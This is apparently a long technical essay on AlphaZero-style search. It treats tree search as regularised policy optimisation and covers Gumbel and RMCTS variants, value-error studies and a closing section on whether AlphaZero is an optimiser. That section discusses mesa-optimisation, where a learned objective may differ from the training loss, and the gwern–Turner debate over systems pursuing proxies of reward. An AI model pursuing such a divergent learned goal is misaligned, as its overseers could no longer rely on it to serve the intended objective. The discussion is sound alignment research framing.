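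A search has to keep returning to moves that look bad, because its value estimates may be wrong. But some of this exploration ends up in the training target, so the network learns to give a bad move more probability than its estimated value justifies. Which effect matters more is an empirical question. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, call the softmax formula appealing and easy to calculate. They suspect, but did not test, that it lowers the probability of the least favoured moves too much.

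The derivation works for a family of penalties, each of which corresponds to a different selection rule. One of these rules is a version of UCT to which Grill and colleagues add a prior.

| Penalty | Solution | Selection rule whose visits follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL[p, y] | λp / (α − q) | PUCT: q + c·p·√N / (1 + n) |
| 2 − 2 Σ √(p·y) | λ²p / (α − q)² | UCT with a prior: q + c·√(p·log N / (1 + n)) |
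| KL[y, p] | proportional to p·exp(q/λ) | q + λ·log(p / (1 + n)) |

For UCT, λ is c√(log N / (|A| + N)), which also shrinks at roughly 1/√N. The penalty is a form of the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions. A bad move's share falls inversely with the square of the gap between α and the move's value, which puts UCT between the other two. If the prior is the same for every move, the rule reduces to ordinary UCT with a rescaled constant, so the older search also solves a regularised problem of this kind, with a uniform prior.

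Weichart reverses the derivation to design new selection rules. The method starts from an exploration bonus that has no prior, finds the penalty that would produce it, inserts the network's prior into that penalty, and derives the new rule from the result. It gave two new rules when applied to a bonus that accounts for how much a move's results vary, one of them a counterpart of PUCT. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, networks trained with the counterpart scored higher than those trained with PUCT on two games with random events and about the same on the deterministic ones. The counterpart took no measurable extra time. This is good evidence that the optimisation view does more than redescribe PUCT, since it led to rules that no one had found by trial and error.

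### Trust regions: TRPO and MPO

Penalising departures from the old policy was already standard in reinforcement learning without search. The usual reason is that action values describe what happens when the old policy makes all the later decisions. A very different policy will reach different situations, where those values are no longer a reliable guide. Algorithms therefore restrict each update to a "trust region" of policies similar to the old one.

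Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, known as TRPO, turned this idea into a guarantee. Let J(π) be the true performance of a policy π, and let L(π) be an estimate of it that uses the old policy's action values and assumes that π reaches the same situations as the old policy. They proved that

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max KL[π_old, π],

where the maximum runs over all situations. At π = π_old, the two sides are equal. If an algorithm chooses the policy that maximises the right-hand side, its true performance therefore can't fall.

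The constant is C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which each step discounts later rewards and ε is the largest advantage (in absolute value) that any action has over the old policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is about 40,000. Schulman and colleagues found that using the penalty coefficient from their theory would make the updates very small. Their practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence. This loses the strict guarantee, but performance still tended to improve steadily in their experiments.

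The guarantee doesn't apply to AlphaZero either. L adds up the gains over a whole run, about 100 steps at γ = 0.99, so the penalty comparable to λ is roughly 400 per step. In the example λ was 0.10, and it keeps shrinking as the search gets longer. AlphaZero plausibly succeeds with a much weaker penalty partly because the search recalculates its values for the current position and allows for better play afterwards, but this explanation doesn't establish the guarantee.

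*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm, MPO, that resembles AlphaZero's training procedure more closely than TRPO does. MPO first finds the best new policy for each sampled situation separately, whether or not a network can represent it. Its penalty is KL[new, old], so this policy is the softmax. MPO then fits the network to these policies by supervised learning. AlphaZero follows the same two steps but uses a tree search for the first. TRPO instead adjusts the network's weights directly. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) calls MPO's approach indirect and TRPO's direct.

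The search thus follows MPO's procedure but uses TRPO's penalty. Grill and colleagues list TRPO among the methods that use KL[new, old], but the formula in the TRPO paper puts the old policy first, as PUCT's objective does. The order makes no difference to the guarantee, because the proof only requires a limit on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and is the same in both directions. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses this fact to swap the order in its own trust region.

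AlphaZero, TRPO and MPO all use values in much the same way. The largest remaining difference between AlphaZero and the other two is where the values come from. TRPO estimates them from complete runs of the old policy, and MPO trains a second network to predict them. AlphaZero computes them with a tree search, which needs a model of the game.

### Computing the solution directly

If visit counts only approximate y*, a program might do without them. Frankston and Howard built such a program, RMCTS, which uses the exact solution at every position in the tree.

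An ordinary tree search must run its simulations in sequence, since each result affects where the next one goes. The graphics processor running the network therefore spends much of its time waiting for single positions. RMCTS lays out the whole tree in advance. At a position with N simulations, it uses one to call the network and divides the other N − 1 among the moves in proportion to the prior. It can then send all the positions at the same depth to the network in one batch.

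It then works backwards from the leaves. At each position it uses the moves' values and priors to solve for α with a few steps of Newton's method, then computes y*. The value it passes up is almost entirely the average of the moves' values, weighted by y*, with the network's own estimate counting as one simulation out of N.

Frankston and Howard use a tiny one-player game to illustrate how the improvement at the root depends on the improvement further down. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left gives −3 and right gives 2. The prior is uniform, and the program has 1,003 simulations. At the second choice, the solution gives the −3 option a probability of only 0.004, so the position is worth about 1.98. At the first choice, the program therefore goes right with a probability of 0.984. If it had valued the second position by following the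 prior, it would have got (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5 and gone left.

For one Othello position with 1,024 simulations, the ordinary search took 390 milliseconds and RMCTS took 8.9, making RMCTS 44 times as fast. The advantage is smaller during training, because programs search many games at once and the ordinary search can also send positions in batches. With 64 positions at a time and 512 simulations each, RMCTS was 5.5 times as fast in Othello and 4.4 times as fast in Connect-4.

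RMCTS uses its simulations less efficiently than conventional search because it can't shift them towards moves that turn out well. In 64 games of Othello, with the same network and 256 simulations per move on both sides, it lost by an average of 4.0 discs. With 512 simulations per move to its opponent's 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took 0.18 seconds per game, compared with 2.3 for conventional search. Networks trained with RMCTS matched the quality of conventionally trained ones in about a third of the time.

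The networks were small and played Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, so it isn't clear that the results would carry over to full-size Go. With 200 moves per position and simulations divided strictly by the prior, a good move that the network had underrated would get very few simulations. Still, RMCTS has no PUCT rule and doesn't use visit counts as a policy, yet it trains networks that are just as good. In these games at least, the regularised optimisation was enough to improve the policy without them.

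### Where the values and the prior come from

The objective uses the estimates q(a), so raising the policy's estimated value raises its true value only if those estimates are good enough. Suppose that in the three-move example, the true value of B is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The prior policy then has a true value of 0.46, while the exact solution to the optimisation problem has a true value of 0.439, so the search has made the policy worse. If more simulations repeat the same error, the smaller λ shifts the policy further towards B. After 15,000 simulations, B would have 94% of the probability and the policy's true value would be about 0.41.

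More simulations correct many errors, and UCT eventually converges to the best move, but Coquelin and Munos showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007) that this can take an extremely long time. UCT's exploration bonus comes from a statistical bound for independent samples from a fixed distribution. A move's results in a tree don't meet these conditions, because they depend on which replies the search is currently exploring further down. Coquelin and Munos constructed a tree in which the best reward lies at the end of one long branch, and leaving the branch early looks better than leaving it late. The time UCT needs to find the reward grows at least as fast as exp(exp(D)), where D is the depth of the tree. UCT's visits follow its regularised solution throughout, because Grill and colleagues' result holds for any set of values, but the values are misleading for most of that time.

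Such extreme cases are rare in real games, and a trained network's evaluations can help the search avoid many of these traps. But the quality of the result then depends on how good those evaluations are, which the derivation doesn't cover.

The prior is also an input, and it enters the formula only as a list of probabilities, one for each move. The solution therefore doesn't depend on how those probabilities were produced. They could have come from a lookup table, a human expert or a network that ran its own search.

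## When a short search fails to improve the policy

Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B draw and C wins, so their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the prior scores 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two moves with the highest priors evaluates only A and B. It correctly values both at 0 and plays one of them, so it scores 0, which is worse than sampling from the prior.

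The example comes from Danihelka and colleagues. AlphaZero's PUCT rule fails in the same way. If the prior breaks the initial tie, the first simulation goes to A and the second to B. The third returns to A, because half of A's prior (0.25) is more than C's 0.2, and only the fourth reaches C. After two simulations, the visit distribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Training on it would push C's prior towards zero, so later searches would take longer to find the winning move. After four simulations, the distribution is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which scores 0.25 compared with the prior's 0.2, so the search has begun to improve the policy.

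AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, which will sometimes lead the search to try C, but this isn't guaranteed. Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise can also make an already optimal prior worse.

These failures matter much less with 800 or 1,600 simulations. They become a problem when simulations are few relative to the number of possible moves, which can reach 362 in full-size Go, counting the pass.

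### Why visit counts make poor targets

In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill and colleagues give three reasons why visit counts work poorly when the search runs few simulations. First, when the search discovers a strong continuation, the move's estimated value rises at once, but its share of the visits may take many more simulations to catch up. Second, visits are whole numbers, so after five simulations every probability in the target is a multiple of 0.2. Third, the target can improve on the prior only for moves the search has tried at least once, and trying some moves requires a large simulation budget.

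Grill and colleagues propose using the exact solution of the regularised objective instead of visit counts. In their *Ms. Pac-Man* tests, both versions of MuZero did worse with 5 simulations per move than with 50, but at 5 the exact version learned faster and ended with a clearly higher score. From about 24 simulations, the two were comparable. They also tested the changes one component at a time. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target, while using it to search or to choose moves added little. This supports their explanation that coarse visit counts were poor training targets.

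The same pattern appeared on Cheetah Run, a simulated running task with six controls, each with five settings. The visit-count version's score depended heavily on the number of simulations, whereas the exact version did well at every number tested.

The exact solution still needs values for moves the search hasn't visited. Grill and colleagues start these at the lowest value found anywhere in the tree, which can penalise a good move. Suppose B in the example is worth 0.1 instead of 0, so the prior scores 0.23. After one visit each to A and B, C gets the lowest value so far, 0. With c = 1.25, the exact solution is then (0.453, 0.366, 0.181), which scores 0.218, less than the prior.

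### Sampling moves with Gumbel noise

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search so that it provably improves the policy with any number of simulations, if the values are correct. Their program chooses which moves to search by sampling from the prior, so every move has a chance of being searched. For each move, it draws an independent random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution (−log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1) and adds it to the move's logit, which is the logarithm of its prior up to a constant. The move with the highest total is an exact random sample from the prior, and the n moves with the highest totals are a sample of n moves drawn from the prior without replacement.

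The program searches these n moves and plays the one with the highest

g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a)),

where q(a) is the value found by the search and σ is any increasing function. In the original example, a sample of two moves includes C with probability 0.49. If σ gives the values enough weight, the program plays C whenever it has sampled it, and the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

The proof of improvement compares two moves under the same random numbers. Let x be the move with the highest g + logit, which a player sampling from the raw network would have made. It is always among the n moves that the program searches. If the program plays some other move y, then y has a lower g + logit than x but a higher total once σ(q) is added. So σ(q(y)) must be greater than σ(q(x)), which means that y has the higher value. The program's move is therefore at least as good as the raw network's for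 any random numbers, and so also on average. The argument depends on using the same g to sample the moves and to choose between them, because the prior would count twice if the final choice used fresh noise.

So far, one visit has been enough to reveal a move's value. In a real tree search, each visit gives only a rough estimate, and the program has to decide how to divide its visits. PUCT is a variant of a rule for collecting as much reward as possible over all the simulations together. At the root this is the wrong aim, because only the final choice matters. Danihelka and colleagues replaced PUCT there with Sequential Halving, an existing method for finding the best of several options on a fixed budget. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, it has four phases of about 50 simulations each:

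| Phase | Moves remaining | Visits to each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 |

After each phase, the program drops the half of the remaining moves with the lowest g + logit + σ(q), and it plays the last move left. For board games, σ multiplies the value q by the sum of 50 and the number of visits to the most visited move, so the prior has less influence as the search gets longer.

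### A training target for unvisited moves

The network could simply learn to predict the move that the search chose. But the search has also estimated the values of other moves, and Danihelka and colleagues use these to build a fuller target. They first fill in the missing values. A move that the search visited keeps its estimate, and every other move gets v, the average value of the moves under the prior. Writing q̃ for the completed list, the new target is

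π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(σ(q̃(a))),

or in other words a softmax of the logits plus the transformed values. Giving an unvisited move the value v treats it as neither better nor worse than the current policy.

In the example, suppose the search has visited A and B, and the program has the exact value v = 0.2. The completed values are (0, 0, 0.2). If σ multiplies by 5, the target is about (0.37, 0.22, 0.40), which scores 0.40. C's probability has doubled without a visit, because A and B both turned out worse than the average and C therefore had to be better.

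The proof of improvement starts from the sum of π(a)(q(a) − v) over all moves, which is zero by the definition of v. Compared with an unvisited move, the formula multiplies a visited move's probability by a factor of at least 1 if its value is above v, and at most 1 if its value is below v. These factors enlarge the positive terms of the sum and shrink the negative ones, so the new sum can't be below zero. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't change its sign, so the new policy is worth at least v.

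In practice the program has to estimate v. It averages the value network's output with the values of the visited moves, and gives the visited moves more weight as the search gets longer.

### Learning from two simulations

Danihelka and colleagues call the redesigned programs Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero. On 9×9 Go, they trained networks with 2 to 200 simulations per move, then tested all of them with 800. MuZero failed to learn with 16 simulations or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. Sequential Halving can't explain the improvement in the *Ms. Pac-Man* runs with 18 simulations or fewer, because those runs didn't use it.

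The advantage largely disappears in longer searches. At 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or slightly beat MuZero at full-size Go, and Gumbel AlphaZero was no worse than AlphaZero at chess. AlphaZero's original rules work well in long enough searches, which is probably why nobody had needed to replace them.

Short searches make training much faster. On 9×9 Go, training ran 5.9 times as fast with 32 simulations as with 200, and 24 times as fast with 4, as long as the hardware for updating the network could keep up. But the guarantee is only that the target is no worse than the prior. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that low-compute searches that mostly repeat the network's top-ranked move may produce many training positions but little new information about which moves to play.

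### When the values are wrong

Both proofs require correct action values. Suppose the network in the original example mistakes the winning move C for a loss and values it at −1. Whenever the program samples C, it also samples A or B, and it almost always chooses that other move. The average score drops from 0.2 to about 0, as it did when the search never looked at C.

Search can correct a bad value estimate if it looks far enough ahead to find better information. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles, includes a test on 33 late positions whose true values were known to within a narrow range. The worst-calibrated network's estimates fell outside that range for 79% of the positions, but a search with a small budget brought them inside. When the search looked only one step ahead, its errors correlated with the network's at between 0.40 and 0.86. AlphaZero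 uses a different kind of search, but the same reasoning should apply, because near the end of a game the search can get the result from the rules and depends less on the network's estimates.

The full loop can remain far from correct play even in small games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves with those of exact solvers. In Connect Four, 78.5% of its moves were among the solver's best. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the other moves may not have changed the result. Mistakes matter more in Chomp, where players take turns removing squares from a grid and whoever takes the last one loses. AlphaZero found a winning move in 60.9% of the positions that had one on a 9×10 board, and in 47.4% on a 10×11 board. Adding the solver's best moves to the training targets, with the search unchanged, raised these figures to 94.8%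 and 100%. The network could evidently represent much better play than it had learned from the search. Kong and colleagues argue that errors in the policy and the value feed into the next round's targets, although their experiment doesn't separate the two.

Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Beyond the Data*, measured how much value errors alone weaken a search. Their program drafts teams for the video game *Heroes of the Storm*, using an AlphaZero-style search and a network that predicts the winner from the two teams. The network learned from 1.94 million human drafts. To get true values, they fitted a statistical model to the same games and drew simulated worlds from it, in which every team had a known strength. Replacing the network's estimates with the true values raised the search's win probability by 1.6 percentage points on average, and by up to 6 in some worlds. This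 compares two searches, so it doesn't show that searching was worse than not searching.

In real games, the network was no more wrong about rare teams than about common ones. This matters because the search favours rare teams. About 63% of its teams contained a trio of heroes that people had used together fewer than 25 times, compared with 5% of human teams. The network's main error was a "winner's curse", which arises because the highest of many imperfect estimates tends to be too high. Among the tenth of human teams whose combinations it rated most highly, it overestimated the chance of winning by about 1.4 points, whether the teams were rare or common.

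This would explain why caution about unfamiliar teams helped so little. Segan and colleagues tried lowering a team's value when 20 separately trained networks disagreed about it, but this barely changed the search's choices and made it no stronger. Forbidding rare trios during play lost 2.6 points, because the ban also removed good teams. The loss was only 1.1 points when the policy had trained under the same ban. These effects may differ in size in AlphaZero, whose value network learns from its own games and can correct some of its mistakes.

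Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, instead adjust the improvement step for uncertainty. Gumbel AlphaZero multiplies all the values in a position by the same factor, even if one move has had 50 visits and another has had one. Their operator first computes each move's advantage, meaning its estimated value minus the policy's average, and then multiplies it by

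τ² / (τ² + s²(a)),

where s²(a) is the estimated variance of the error for that move and τ² is a constant. If the two are equal, the advantage counts for half. The program takes s² to be inversely proportional to the number of visits, so a high value from a single simulation moves the policy less than the same value from fifty.

On 9×9 Go with 64 simulations per move, this gained 108 Elo over Gumbel AlphaZero, averaged over five training runs. The lead grew to 277 Elo when the network also predicted a separate value for every move, which gives the search a better estimate than v for unvisited moves. Gumbel AlphaZero got worse with these extra predictions, presumably because it had no way to discount the unreliable ones. But when all the programs used the same fixed network, the new operator without the extra predictions did worse than the standard one at 8 and 24 simulations, though Oren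 and colleagues had tuned it for 64.

The correction assumes that errors are independent and average out to zero. But a network's errors often recur in similar positions, and the visit count then makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. Oren and colleagues note that the visits have a related bias, because a move collects many of them partly when its first few results happen to look good.

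## Which part of AlphaZero is an optimiser: the training loop, the search or the network

AlphaZero contains at least two processes that search for improvements. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, and the tree search explores possible continuations of a game to find those with better results. Whether the trained network is a third such process depends on what happens inside it and on what "optimiser" means. Four definitions are in common use, and they lead to different answers about the network.

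### Four definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest definition. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective, and represents that objective explicitly. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it and the cap itself runs no search.

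The same distinction applies to a trained network. Gradient descent is the *base optimiser*. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the criterion its search applies is the *mesa-objective*. No programmer writes the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the training loss. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from the *behavioural objective*, the goal an observer would infer from behaviour alone. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. A network whose behavioural objective is winning therefore need not represent winning internally.

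Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that this definition leaves out many powerful systems, and splits optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can construct any candidate, get a score for it and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process acts in the world and can't go back to try a different path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, corrects its course as it flies, and may do so using fixed formulas and no search. Demski counts game-tree search as selection, even though its scores are only estimates. On this view, a chess program in a match is a controller that runs a selection process before each move.

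Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't separate the optimiser from the thing it acts on. A program that finds √2 by gradient descent qualifies, because it still reaches the answer if someone overwrites its current estimate with a debugger halfway through. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because a nudge to one ball changes where they come to rest. A feed-forward network that finds faces in images doesn't qualify either.

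The last definition comes from Millidge (2022), *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which calls optimisation direct if the system works out the best answer to each problem as it comes up, and gives Monte Carlo tree search as the classic example. Amortised optimisation instead uses a dataset of solved problems to learn a function from problems to answers, then applies that function to new problems. AlphaZero does both. Its search approximately solves the regularised problem for the current position, and repeats most of this work for the next one. Training looks for one set of weights that fits the search's answers across all the stored positions, and the network can then answer any position in a single pass.

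With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best answer, while an amortised optimiser finds the best possible model of its dataset, including the mistakes in the data. In AlphaZero, that best possible model changes during training, because each improved network helps the search produce better data. But at any given moment, the network is still learning to reproduce the search's results, which may be wrong.

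### Applying the definitions

The table applies each definition to the training loop, the tree search, the raw network and the full player.

| Component | Searches internally for a high score? | Selection or control? | Reaches its target despite disturbance? | Direct or amortised? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training loop | Yes, over weights | Selection | Yes | Direct over weights; its product is amortised |
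| Tree search | Yes, over moves | Selection | Yes, if its evaluations are sound | Direct |
| Raw network | Unknown | Control | Not within one pass; yes over a game against weaker opponents | Amortised, perhaps with direct optimisation inside |
| Full player | Yes, in its tree search | Control, with selection inside | Yes, over a game | Both |

The training loop is clearly an optimiser, although the objective in its code isn't winning. The training loss measures how well the network predicts the search's moves and the results of games. A network that predicted both perfectly would get a perfect score even if the games were terrible. Playing strength rises because the search keeps improving the moves that the network is trained to predict. AlphaGo Zero also compared networks by match results, requiring a new network to win 55% of games against the current best, but AlphaZero dropped this test.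 The loop meets Flint's definition because it goes from random weights to strong play and would presumably recover if part of the network were scrambled during training.

The tree search also qualifies on every definition. It tries out explicit moves, and its code favours those with a high mean value Q. If someone overwrote one of those values with a false number, later simulations would gradually average out the error. The selection process also contains some control, because each simulation takes time and PUCT, the rule that decides where to send the next one, has to choose well every time. PUCT is derived from rules for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, and Demski classes that problem as control.

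The search maximises Q, which is explicit in that anyone can read it from the program's memory. But except where a simulation reaches the end of the game, Q is an average of the network's value estimates. The objective is therefore only as clear as the network's method of evaluating positions.

Whether the raw network is an optimiser is contested. Under the strict definition, it is one only if its layers compare candidate moves or plans, which can't be determined from its moves alone. It is an amortised optimiser by construction, because training fitted it to positions that the search had already worked on. Millidge adds that a network might learn to fit such data by developing a direct optimiser inside itself, which Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimisation.

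The network does better by the looser standards. It can play a whole game well, so it is an effective controller whatever happens inside it. A single pass through the network is not an optimising system in Flint's sense, because if someone changes a number in an early layer, nothing steers the later layers back to the same answer. But the network, the board and a weaker opponent together do form an optimising system, because the game tends to end with the network winning from many different positions, whatever the opponent replies. Flint argues that there is often no answer to which part of such a system does the optimising, just as there is no answer to whether the fuel pump is the part of a car that does the driving.

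The stricter definitions nonetheless matter in practice. A direct optimiser with enough computation can find a move unlike anything in its training games, while an amortised one is limited by how well its learned function generalises to unfamiliar positions. Two networks with the same record on ordinary positions could therefore behave very differently on strange ones.

### The dispute between gwern and Turner

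The full player contains an optimiser because programmers wrote one into it. In a 2024 online exchange, the pseudonymous writer gwern and the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disagreed about what the player optimises for.

In an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people misread the word "reward" in reinforcement learning. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and so on. The robot doesn't need to represent the reward, let alone want it, for this to happen. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

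One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects will score as well as one that heads for the goal. A note from 2023 limits the argument of Turner's essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE.

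gwern regards AlphaZero as a plain counterexample, and a more relevant one than REINFORCE, since advanced systems can be expected to plan. Monte Carlo tree search is optimal in the limit. As the tree grows, it approaches the complete game tree, with the true result at the end of every branch, and any errors in the network's evaluations wash out. The full player will give up pieces if that wins the game, whatever it has learned about the value of pieces. On this view, the network is a cache: a store of earlier search results that saves the search from repeating them. Adding a cache to a program makes it faster and doesn't change what it computes.

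Turner replied that the essay's lesson extends to AlphaZero. Reward trained the part of the network that evaluates leaf positions, and the search then amplifies those evaluations. The combined system need not directly optimise reward or have it as a goal. It may instead pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner accepted that reward would be the system's target if most of the optimisation came from tree search on the actual reward, but denied that this describes AlphaZero.

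### What happens with unlimited simulations

gwern's claim about the limit has a complicated history. The original proof that UCT, the older search rule, converges to the right values dates from 2006. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in it: the proof relied on an independence between simulations that a tree search doesn't have. They repaired the result by giving the search a larger exploration bonus, which grows as a power of the number of visits and not just as its logarithm. AlphaZero's bonus also grows as a power, though not the same one.

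For AlphaZero's own rule, in a game without chance and with a limit on its length, the following informal argument reaches the same conclusion.

1. The network gives every legal move a prior P above zero. If the search ignores a move, the bonus c·P·√N/(1 + n) keeps growing with the total visits N while the move's own count n stands still, so the search always comes back to it. Every position in the game therefore gets visits without limit.
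2. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules supply the exact result.
3. One move earlier, a move that is worse than the best one by Δ gets at most about c·P·√N/Δ visits. As a share of N, this shrinks towards zero, so the average result approaches the value of the best move.
4. The network's own estimate for the position counts as a single visit out of N, and its weight also shrinks to zero. The same reasoning then applies one move earlier again, and so on back to the root.

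So gwern is right about the limit, at least for AlphaZero. The second step of the argument fails for MuZero. As Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, AlphaZero's search uses the true result when a simulation reaches a finished game, while MuZero's search always uses the value its network predicts. A longer search can at best bring MuZero closer to correct play in the game as its network models it.

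### What happens with 800

AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, which makes over 1,200 two-move sequences. Go has about 200 legal moves per position, which makes about 40,000. The search therefore can't examine every two-move sequence, and for most of the game nearly all its leaf values come from the network.

Shah, Xie and Xu also worked out how the evaluator's errors affect a limited search. If the evaluator is wrong by up to ε₀, then n simulations in a tree of fixed depth estimate the root's value with an error of at most

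δ·ε₀ + O(1/√n),

where δ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth. More simulations remove the second term. They do nothing to the first, which shrinks only if the tree gets deeper. Even that depends on their setting, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A win in chess counts in full however far away it is, so in the worst case an evaluation error can arrive at the root at its original size, unless the search gets to the end of the game.

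The search can take extremely long to find the best reward. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) analysed AlphaZero's selection rule on a 20-step version of the tree that Coquelin and Munos had used as a hard case for UCT. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, but continuing through all 20 gives 1. With equal priors, no network evaluating the positions, and an exploration constant of 4, their formula gives a minimum of 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷, before the search first finds the best reward. (The paper states a figure above 10²⁰⁰, which is more than its own formula gives for these settings.) Trying every possible sequence of 20 two-way choices would take about a million simulations.

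A program could avoid this trap by never revisiting finished games, and a network that had learned the value of continuing would solve the problem almost immediately. But then the solution would come from the evaluator, not from the guarantee of convergence.

Whether the search corrects the network's values depends heavily on the priors, which come from the same network. For a rough estimate, suppose the network gives the same wrong value to every position in some part of the game, and the mistake shows only at the end of one line of play, 20 moves later. When all the values are equal, the search divides its visits in proportion to the priors. If the network gives each move on that line a prior of 0.9, about 12% of the simulations will reach the end, or nearly 100 out of 800. With priors of 0.7, the expected number is less than one. With priors of 0.5, it would take about a million simulations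 to reach the end once.

### How much of the work the evaluator does

Turner's claim that most of the optimisation comes from the evaluator is partly open to experiment. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a value network for several games with no tree search at all. Their program looks one move ahead. For each position s, it computes

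y(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) − V(s′)],

where R is the result if move a ends the game and zero otherwise, s′ is the position after the move, and V(s′) is the network's value for the opponent, who moves next. It then trains the network to output y(s). During self-play it usually makes the move with the highest score, but makes a random move 30% of the time in the smaller games so as to see more of the possible positions.

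Training was stable in every game Boige and colleagues tried, although researchers have long known that learning from one's own estimates in this way can be unstable. On Connect Four, 7×7 Hex and a set of artificial games, all with known correct values, the network's values were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero program trained on the same number of examples. Choosing moves by looking one step ahead with these values was competitive with AlphaZero's full tree search and took much less computation.

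Boige and colleagues also swapped the evaluator while keeping the search fixed. MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program for 9×9 Go and Othello, played better with the same 200 simulations per move when its search kept its own priors but took its leaf values from the new network. This is fairly direct evidence that evaluator quality limits the full player at ordinary search lengths. Still, they conclude that tree search remains useful for turning good values into good moves. Their exact comparisons come from small games.

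The experiment supports Turner's claim about where the strength comes from. It gives less support to the idea that the system pursues something other than winning, because the evaluator did well by being closer to the true results of the games. An evaluator can supply most of a system's strength and still measure the right thing. Turner's worry matters in practice only if the evaluator's errors are systematic, so that it reliably favours some feature of positions over winning from them.

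There are two reasons to expect some errors of this kind. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that training has far fewer independent targets for the value than for the policy, because all the positions in a game share one final result. That result can also misrepresent a position. In the Connect Four games that Kong and colleagues collected from AlphaZero's self-play, an exact solver rated 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but in 117 of them (14%) that player went on to win because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. An evaluator trained on these results learns how games between copies of AlphaZero turn out, rather than the value under perfect play.

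Kong and colleagues also noticed that on the larger rectangular Chomp boards, AlphaZero played correct moves only sporadically early in the game and consistently only near the end, when most of the board had gone. One would expect this if the search overrides the network's evaluation once it can reach the end of the game. However, small positions are also easier for the network to judge, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

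### The network as a cache

The word "amortisation", which gwern also uses, describes AlphaZero's network better than "cache" does. An ordinary cache stores the exact output of a computation and returns it when the same input comes up again, whereas the network returns an approximation, mostly for positions that no search has examined.

In AlphaZero, only the policy output stores search results, because the value output is trained on the final results of games. MuZero's network is closer to a cache of search results on Atari games, where the value's training target combines the rewards of the next few steps with the search's estimate of what follows.

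The comparison with a cache fails most clearly when an entry is wrong. A wrong cache entry makes a program give wrong answers until something recomputes the entry. In AlphaZero, the network's priors also influence which entries the search checks.

The method of Boige and colleagues supports gwern's position better than AlphaZero does. Each of its training targets is the output of a search one move deep. If the program could update every position exactly, correct values would spread backwards from the end of the game, as in exact policy iteration, until the table of values contained the result of a complete search, carried out in small pieces during training. A real network only approximates such a table, but its evaluations are still, in a sense, the stored results of earlier searches. Turner's argument requires dividing the credit for a good move between "search" and "evaluator", which is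 hard to do when the evaluator itself contains the results of search.

### Selection by reward and the pursuit of victory

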